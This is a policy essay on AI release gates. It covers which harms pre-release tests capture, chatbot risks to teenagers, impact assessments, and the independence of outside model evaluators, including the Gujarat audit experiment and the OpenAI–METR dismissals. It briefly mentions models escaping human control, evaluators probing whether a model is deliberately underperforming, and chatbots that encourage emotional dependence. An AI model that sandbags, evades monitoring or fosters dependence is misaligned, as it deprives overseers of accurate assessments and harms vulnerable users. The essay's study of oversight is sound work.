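The White House's 2026 test for new models covers only hacking. Most other proposals for release gates also cover biological and chemical weapons and models that escape human control. Few would let anyone hold back a model because it made teenagers lonelier, put translators out of work or let one company dominate a market.

There are good reasons for gates to test for only a few harms. A biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could correct the mistake of releasing the model. It takes only one attacker, so testers can learn a lot without studying the millions of ordinary users. And if a model can't help anyone make a weapon, that settles the main question about the risk. But even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would leave most of its effect on jobs unknown, because that effect depends on what employers do.

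### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluations into three levels. They use misinformation as an example:

1. **Capability.** Testers ask the model questions and count its false answers.
2. **Human interaction.** Researchers study whether people believe the false answers, which depends on who they are and how the product presents them.
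3. **Systemic impact.** Researchers study whether false content changes what a society knows or whom it trusts, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (October 2023) found that most of the evaluations it reviewed tested a model's capabilities rather than its effects on users or society. It argues that a model's developer is best placed to test capability, the company that builds a product on the model to study users, and governments and other outsiders to study wider effects. A release gate usually applies to the developer before the model has any users, so it will also tend to focus on capability.

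| Harm | What testers can measure before release | What they cannot know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Which tasks the model can do | Whether employers cut jobs, retrain people or hire more |
| Children | How the model answers a simulated child in distress | Whether real children come to depend on it |
| Discrimination | Whether answers change with a person's name, sex or dialect | Which employers, banks and police forces will use it, and how |
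| Public debate | How false or persuasive its writing is | How many people will see it, and whether they will trust other sources less |
| Market power | Very little | Which businesses will come to rely on it, and whether competitors survive |

Even the measurements in the middle column can be flawed. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotypes that included harmless word pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

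But a company can study some effects on people before a general release. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people lose skills, or fail to learn them, when AI does the work. In one, almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI help did the tasks better but were worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved. In another, with 52 novice programmers, those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, and they did not work significantly faster. A developer could run either experiment with an unreleased model, though neither would show whether a profession loses its skills over ten years.

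### Did industry narrow the meaning of safety?

Some critics think the short list also suits the companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) hold that engineers can call a system safe only in relation to a level of risk that society has accepted. In a democracy, they argue, representatives and regulators should set that level, and technical experts should only estimate the risk. They take this division of labor from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have substituted their own weaker standards and justified them by citing competition with China and speculative existential risks.

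The evidence is mostly a comparison of definitions. In traditional engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a target derived from an accepted level of risk. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set the target. The strictest level in one engineering standard allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while the AI companies write about avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number.

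The comparison supports the claim that companies are setting their own standards, but it gives little evidence of why. Khlaaf and West are too dismissive of dangerous capabilities, which they treated as largely speculative in April 2025. A year later, an Anthropic model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Their point about context has held up better. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, no test of a general-purpose model can establish that it is safe both in a weapons system and for a lonely 14-year-old.

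Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, focus more on how companies use safety work to influence the law. They adapt a theory by the legal scholar Tim Wu that distinguishes avoiding a law from changing it. A company might avoid privacy law by training on synthetic data, which arguably isn't personal data. It might change future law by promoting evaluations. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too "nascent" to support binding rules. The companies then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives legislators a reason to wait.

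OpenAI made this argument in 2023, using the word "nascent", and Anthropic made it about SB 1047 in 2024. Yew and Judge do not show that it caused any legislature to leave out harms to children or jobs. They say that a safety technique can both protect people and serve a company's political interests. If so, a company's benefit from a test is no reason to discard it.

Data on company reporting give the critics some further support. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined how much detail 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources published after release gave on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of data workers. On a scale of 0 to 3, the developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of the gap arises because the researchers looked for outside studies that dealt with these subjects, whereas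 a developer's report could score zero for ignoring them.

The researchers also found that developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that developers could measure these costs. One developer told them that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

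A subject can also look untestable because researchers have neglected it. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on risks to thinking and mental health. They suggest several reasons, including industry's influence on academic research, but acknowledge that these are largely their own impressions. The most common safety topics were false information and discrimination. A lack of research therefore can't be the main reason that release gates omit discrimination, though a large literature may not contain a usable passing standard.

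Industry seems to have had more influence on whether rules were binding than on which harms they covered. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047 even though the bill was narrow. The three-level framework, which calls for much broader evaluation, came from 13 Google DeepMind employees. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception, since it lost its mandatory assessment of discrimination during a period of heavy lobbying.

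### Should catastrophes come first?

Defenders of a narrow gate can reply that catastrophes deserve priority. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 50,000 people, an expected toll of 50 deaths a year. Suppose also that a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of its 20 million young users each year, or 200 people. These totals alone do not settle which risk matters more. But officials could notice the chatbot's harms after a few dozen cases and order a change, while the first attack could kill 50,000 people before they had any such warning. This is a strong reason to use a release gate for catastrophes, but it does not justify doing nothing about the chatbot.

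People who worry about catastrophes and people who worry about everyday harms often have the same political opponents. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* makes this argument, citing how Meta, IBM and the investor Marc Andreessen lobbied against regulation. The two groups still compete for legislators' time and a small number of qualified evaluators.

Another reply is that other laws already cover ordinary harms. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not an employer uses AI, and people can sue over defective products. Some states have also passed laws on particular uses of AI. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks.

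The strength of this reply depends on how well the other laws work. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), the attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed laws on children's online safety and privacy. Anyone who defends a narrow gate by pointing to other laws should therefore oppose overriding those laws without a replacement.

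### A companion chatbot that passes

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that acts as a friend, remembers what users tell it and messages them when they have been away. The chatbot can't hack anything, refuses to discuss weapons and has never tried to escape its developer's control, so it passes every catastrophic-risk test. If the company built it on another developer's model, it might not have to run those tests, because most frontier rules apply to whoever trained the model.

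The chatbot could still harm young users, and testers could find some of the problems before release. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 general-purpose chatbots in 32,555 conversations with an AI model playing a teenager. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A second AI model graded the chatbots' answers on 22 criteria.

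Chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without special instructions. When the researchers told them that the user was a teenager and to put safety first, the rate fell to 24.9%. The instructions cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. The researchers counted a failure if a chatbot broke a criterion in any version of a scenario, so these are not failure rates for single conversations.

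The study's conversations lasted at most 20 exchanges and involved no real teenagers, so the study cannot show how many young people a chatbot harms. It does show that a regulator could include some tests for young users in a release gate. The researchers did not test companion apps, which might do worse on emotional dependence if their makers instruct them to encourage attachment.

Testing a chatbot's answers one at a time could miss the main problem. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, notes that a system can be unsafe because of how it manages a relationship, even if it never produces a harmful sentence. An impact assessment would be more likely to find this. Assessors would ask who is likely to use the product, whether the company earns more when users stay longer, how a user can leave, and whether the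 chatbot replaces friends or supplements them. They could also consult teenagers and run a trial.

Chalkidis and Søgaard describe one such trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. People who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the link does not prove that ChatGPT made users lonelier. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that the findings may not apply to adolescents.

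Some harms take longer than four weeks to appear. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test models as if every user were a typical adult. It lists five things that affect how easily AI can harm someone: how well they understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning or trying to keep a skill, how much power they have to act on its advice, and how likely it is to replace human contact. Teenagers are vulnerable on three of these. People over 65, for whom hardly any AI rules are designed, are vulnerable on four, since many are less able to judge the system but still control their own money and medical care.

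Longer sessions might mean that adults find a product useful but that teenagers are becoming dependent on it. Williams and Scurrell therefore want monitoring after release to compare users with others their own age. They have not validated their framework, and it would require companies to know more about their users' ages, which creates a privacy problem.

| Method | When it would produce results | What it could find | What it would miss |
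|---|---|---|---|
| Gate for catastrophic risks | Before release | Help with weapons, hacking or escape from control | The danger to young users |
| Gate with simulated teenagers | Before release | Missed warning signs, bad medical advice, encouragement of dependence | Whether real teenagers suffer |
| Impact assessment | Before release, with later updates | Likely users, commercial incentives, early signs from a trial | Effects that nobody predicted or that take years |
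| Monitoring | Weeks to years after release | Growing dependence, injuries, differences between age groups | Nothing in time for the first people harmed |

Governments have mostly relied on the last method. Williams and Scurrell report that 72% of American teenagers surveyed in spring 2025 said they had used AI companions. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that year, and the European Commission's research center began to study young people's chatbot use in July 2026, more than a year after the survey, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026).

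### Could a full assessment be the gate?

A government could require companies to complete an impact assessment before releasing a model, and forbid the release if the expected harm was too great. But an evaluation early enough to influence a technology's design is less accurate than a later one, when the technology is harder to change. Weidinger and colleagues call this Collingridge's dilemma.

Requiring a broad study before a decision can delay it for years, as US environmental law shows. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to assess major projects that would significantly affect the environment. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that a full environmental impact statement had taken four and a half years on average. Pipelines and highways are slow for other reasons too, so comparing them with AI models exaggerates the delay an assessment would cause. In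 2023 Congress set a normal limit of two years, which is still far too long for companies that release new models every few months.

Completing an environmental impact statement doesn't necessarily change an agency's decision. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly described the damage may approve a project even if doing so is unwise. The same could happen with AI if a law required companies to consider job losses but did not specify how many were too many. The 2023 amendments to the act also let a project's sponsor draft the statement under the agency's supervision. This saves officials time but gives the sponsor the first chance to decide which effects look important.

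Vague rules can also let companies escape assessment. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, so outsiders could not tell how many of the rest were violating it. When companies do comply, Williams and Scurrell warn, audits can become rituals that produce documents without making anyone safer.

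A full assessment would also force officials to make choices that no measurement can settle. A model might eliminate 50,000 call center jobs and make medical advice cheaper for ten million people. An official with the power to block the model would be making economic policy, and every company affected would have reason to lobby that official. Legislators could reasonably want that power for themselves. They could still require the company to publish the assessment before release, which would give workers and customers time to respond.

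### A narrow gate with wider duties

Release gates work best for harms that are fast, irreversible and at least partly testable. For most other harms, it makes more sense to require an assessment at release, monitoring afterwards and data access for outside researchers, and to give regulators the power to order changes or withdraw the product. Gates can cover more harms as tests improve. Tests with simulated teenagers are probably good enough to justify blocking the release of an app for young people that repeatedly ignores signs of suicide risk, even though no one can yet predict the app's effect on friendships.

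These duties should apply both to companies that train models and to companies that build products on them. In the mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules that bind only the product maker can make the technology less safe than having no rules, while suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason to avoid a system in which the frontier developer passes a catastrophe test and leaves everything else to app makers.

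The main danger of postponing duties until after release is that nobody will carry them out. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organizations monitored the AI systems they used, and a study that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US drug regulator. Customers and investors will also resist the withdrawal of a product that has millions of users. A staged release would help, because officials could require results from the first 10,000 users before allowing the next million.

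The regulator could allow the companion chatbot for adults first and keep it from teenagers until the chatbot passed the simulated conversations. The regulator could then allow a limited trial with parental consent and compare the teenagers who got the chatbot with similar teenagers who did not. If those with the chatbot saw less of their friends than the others after six months, the company would have to change the product before offering it to everyone.

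## Who chooses, pays and informs the evaluator

Suppose a test finds a certain dangerous ability 80% of the time, and three firms can each run it. If a developer has to hire one firm and publish the result, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can hire all three and publish only the most favorable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, provided the firms' errors are independent. The model is then more than twice as likely to pass, even though all three firms did honest work.

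A developer can get a similar result without hiding any reports by returning each year to the firm that found the least. An evaluator that wants the next contract then has a reason to soften its findings. The developer can also allow too little time or access for a serious search, or insist on changes to the report before anyone else reads it.

### What an evaluator gets to see

An evaluator with only public access cannot test a model before other customers can, and has to work around its safeguards and usage limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three deeper levels of access.

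| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Use the finished product | What it tells everyone | After release |
| 1: black-box | Question the model before release, with and without its safeguards, and read its written reasoning | The model's standing instructions, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
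| 2: grey-box | Also retrain the model on data they choose, and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3: white-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

At the first level, evaluators can find only what their own questions bring out. At the second, they can retrain the model, which can reveal abilities that its safety training suppressed. At the third, they can look for signs inside the model that it is deliberately underperforming. They don't need a copy of the weights for this, because the company can keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators a controlled connection.

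Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public reports, so they may have missed access that companies gave but didn't disclose.

The EU's Code of Practice considers 20 days long enough for most evaluations. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

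The information a developer gives an evaluator can also be limited. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can't check such a statement without seeing those results.

Developers have good reasons to refuse some requests. An evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, or carry know-how to a rival that it also tests. Supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements reduce these risks, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the second level of access now. But a developer with something to hide can also cite security, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the concern is real.

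### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an inspector comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

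The plants chose and paid their auditors. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and they put a randomly chosen half under a new system:

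1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors got higher pay.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The problem was worse for airborne particles. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that about 59% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the standard audits led to citations for only 7%. The new system made a false pass 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

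The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

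Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results might fade after two years if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

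### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators who depend on developers for work face the same conflict of interest. The experiment also suggests that licensing evaluators may not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had certificates they could lose, and many filed false reports anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke private verifiers' licenses, but developers would still hire and pay them. The threat of losing a license would be weak unless someone repeated the tests to check the verifiers' results.

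Other parts of the experiment apply less well to AI. An auditor can take a sample from a plant's outlet with ordinary equipment, but an AI evaluator can't test an unreleased model until the developer provides it. Even an evaluator chosen by lottery would depend on the developer for access.

Repeat checks are also harder to interpret, because two competent teams may get different results from the same model if one of them prompts it better. It would therefore be unfair to punish every evaluator who found less than a later one did. A regulator could have a second team run the same test on the same version of the model. This would expose invented results and careless work, but not a test that was too easy.

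Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to draw from, but few organizations can test a frontier model, and those that can need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields like financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive. The same reasoning applies to evaluators of frontier models.

Finally, the plants cleaned up because honest reports could lead to penalties. California's SB 53 lets a company release a model after reporting that it is dangerous, so more honest reports might have much less effect under that law.

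### A small market with close ties

The evaluator market is hard to measure in dollars, partly because some of the best-known evaluators don't sell their work. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Taking no payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. Irregular, a commercial evaluator, raised $80 million from investors in 2025, eight times CAISI's annual budget.

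The same few evaluators, including METR, Apollo, Irregular and the British institute, keep appearing in the companies' reports. The EU's Code excuses a developer that looks for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none, so its drafters evidently expected a shortage. Demand for evaluators will probably rise as the six companies that signed the White House accord hire the outside auditors they promised.

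An evaluator with a commercial interest can still report bad news. A letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026) describes Irregular as the company's outside evaluator and as the source of one of that summer's incident reports.

People also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Such a career doesn't prove bias, and a rule excluding everyone who had worked for a developer would remove many of the people who know how to do the tests.

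### OpenAI, METR and the three dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company depends on the company's employees to explain what they know. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR's staff and a Redwood Research employee work from its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published a detailed report in late August.

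OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, and the public learned a good deal from it. But when Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs of the incidents, OpenAI did not release them and pointed to the METR and Redwood assessments, among other documents. Casar's office called the response "insufficient". METR could report only on what it could see, so its work could not fully replace the logs.

In October it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals.

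OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

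Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it told him this orally and without details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

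OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a reasonable rule and still be fired mainly for causing trouble. A company may also keep some secrets from an evaluator it has invited in.

Whichever account is correct, other employees will probably say less to evaluators if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. SB 53 offers little help, because it protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says it strongly supports this kind of auditing.

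Other developers have made similar offers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that METR and other evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. But these offers are voluntary, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

### Can government testers stay independent?

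Government testers don't depend on developers for contracts, but they answer to politicians. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a less specific explanation from a department official, who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

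There is a reasonable case for removing Burns, because the head of a testing agency should not have to judge a recent employer, and the public might distrust a favorable result even if it was correct. But the usual remedy is to have someone else handle that company's models. Christiano's history at OpenAI had not kept him out of the same agency two years earlier, and the reported objection to Burns concerned only Anthropic, although he had worked at OpenAI too. If the Post's account is right, the administration seems to have been more worried about its feud with Anthropic than about conflicts of interest in general. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the department has not confirmed it.

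Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not explain why. The director of NIST has run CAISI since then, alongside his main job.

Industry can influence a government tester without hiring it. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so its staff have a reason to avoid offending the developers. Its annual budget is less than Meta spends on federal lobbying in six months. When the Trump administration reorganized the agency in 2025, it described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts this with the agency's earlier mission, which included working with academics and civil society groups. But OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more money and support, which suggests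 that it does not want to prevent the government from testing its models.

Politicians can also use a testing agency for their own purposes. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report that in early 2025 officials told staff at the institute, now called CAISI, to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in AI models. Another administration could give the opposite instruction. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models. If a government publishes the flaws of foreign models but keeps those of domestic models secret, buyers will get a misleading picture even if every test is accurate.

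Secrecy makes industry influence on evaluators harder to detect. Members of Congress have asked about the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its findings, including in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Some people think that CAISI's informal reporting to the White House could bring the agency more money and attention. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but such evidence may never emerge if the findings stay secret.

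### Which remedies are worth the cost?

Legislators could reduce these conflicts of interest in several ways. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choosing lenient evaluators | Evaluators must learn unfamiliar systems | Strong in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Pooled fees | Evaluators softening reports to keep a client | A charge on developers, and an office to run the fund | Strong in Gujarat, as part of a package |
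| Repeat checks | Invented or careless results | A second evaluation of some models | Strong in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Publication rights | Developers hiding or editing reports | Time to remove dangerous details and trade secrets | No experiment |
| Protected access | Developers withholding models, records or staff | Security measures and staff time | Tests on open models, where deeper access revealed more |
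| Government staff | Dependence on developers' fees | $10 million a year in the US, about eight times that in the UK | Mixed |

Publication rights would probably require the fewest resources of these remedies. A law could require a developer to register every outside evaluation before it begins and let the evaluator publish its conclusions, except for details that would help an attacker. In the example of the three firms, the developer could no longer hide the two unfavorable reports. No experiment has tested this remedy, but it would directly stop this kind of abuse.

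Protected access should come next, since the other remedies accomplish little if the evaluator sees almost nothing. The law could set a minimum level of access and amount of time, and require the evaluator to list any requests the developer refused. It could also forbid companies from punishing employees who answer an evaluator's questions under agreed rules. Those rules would have to state in writing what employees may share, which would also protect companies from real leaks.

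The evidence is strongest for random assignment and pooled fees, but these would be harder to arrange with so few evaluators. A regulator could keep a short list of qualified organizations and assign one to each developer by lottery for two or three years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body like FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Such a body could collect the fees and run the lottery, so no developer would choose its own evaluator. However, the developers together might still control the body.

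Government staff are best placed to repeat a sample of the private evaluators' tests. The British institute found failures in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed, which shows how useful a second test can be. But officials should not be the only check, because they could suppress results or direct tests at a company they dislike. Gujarat's system also guards against this problem, because a computer program has assigned the auditors since 2015 and officials can't choose who inspects a particular plant.
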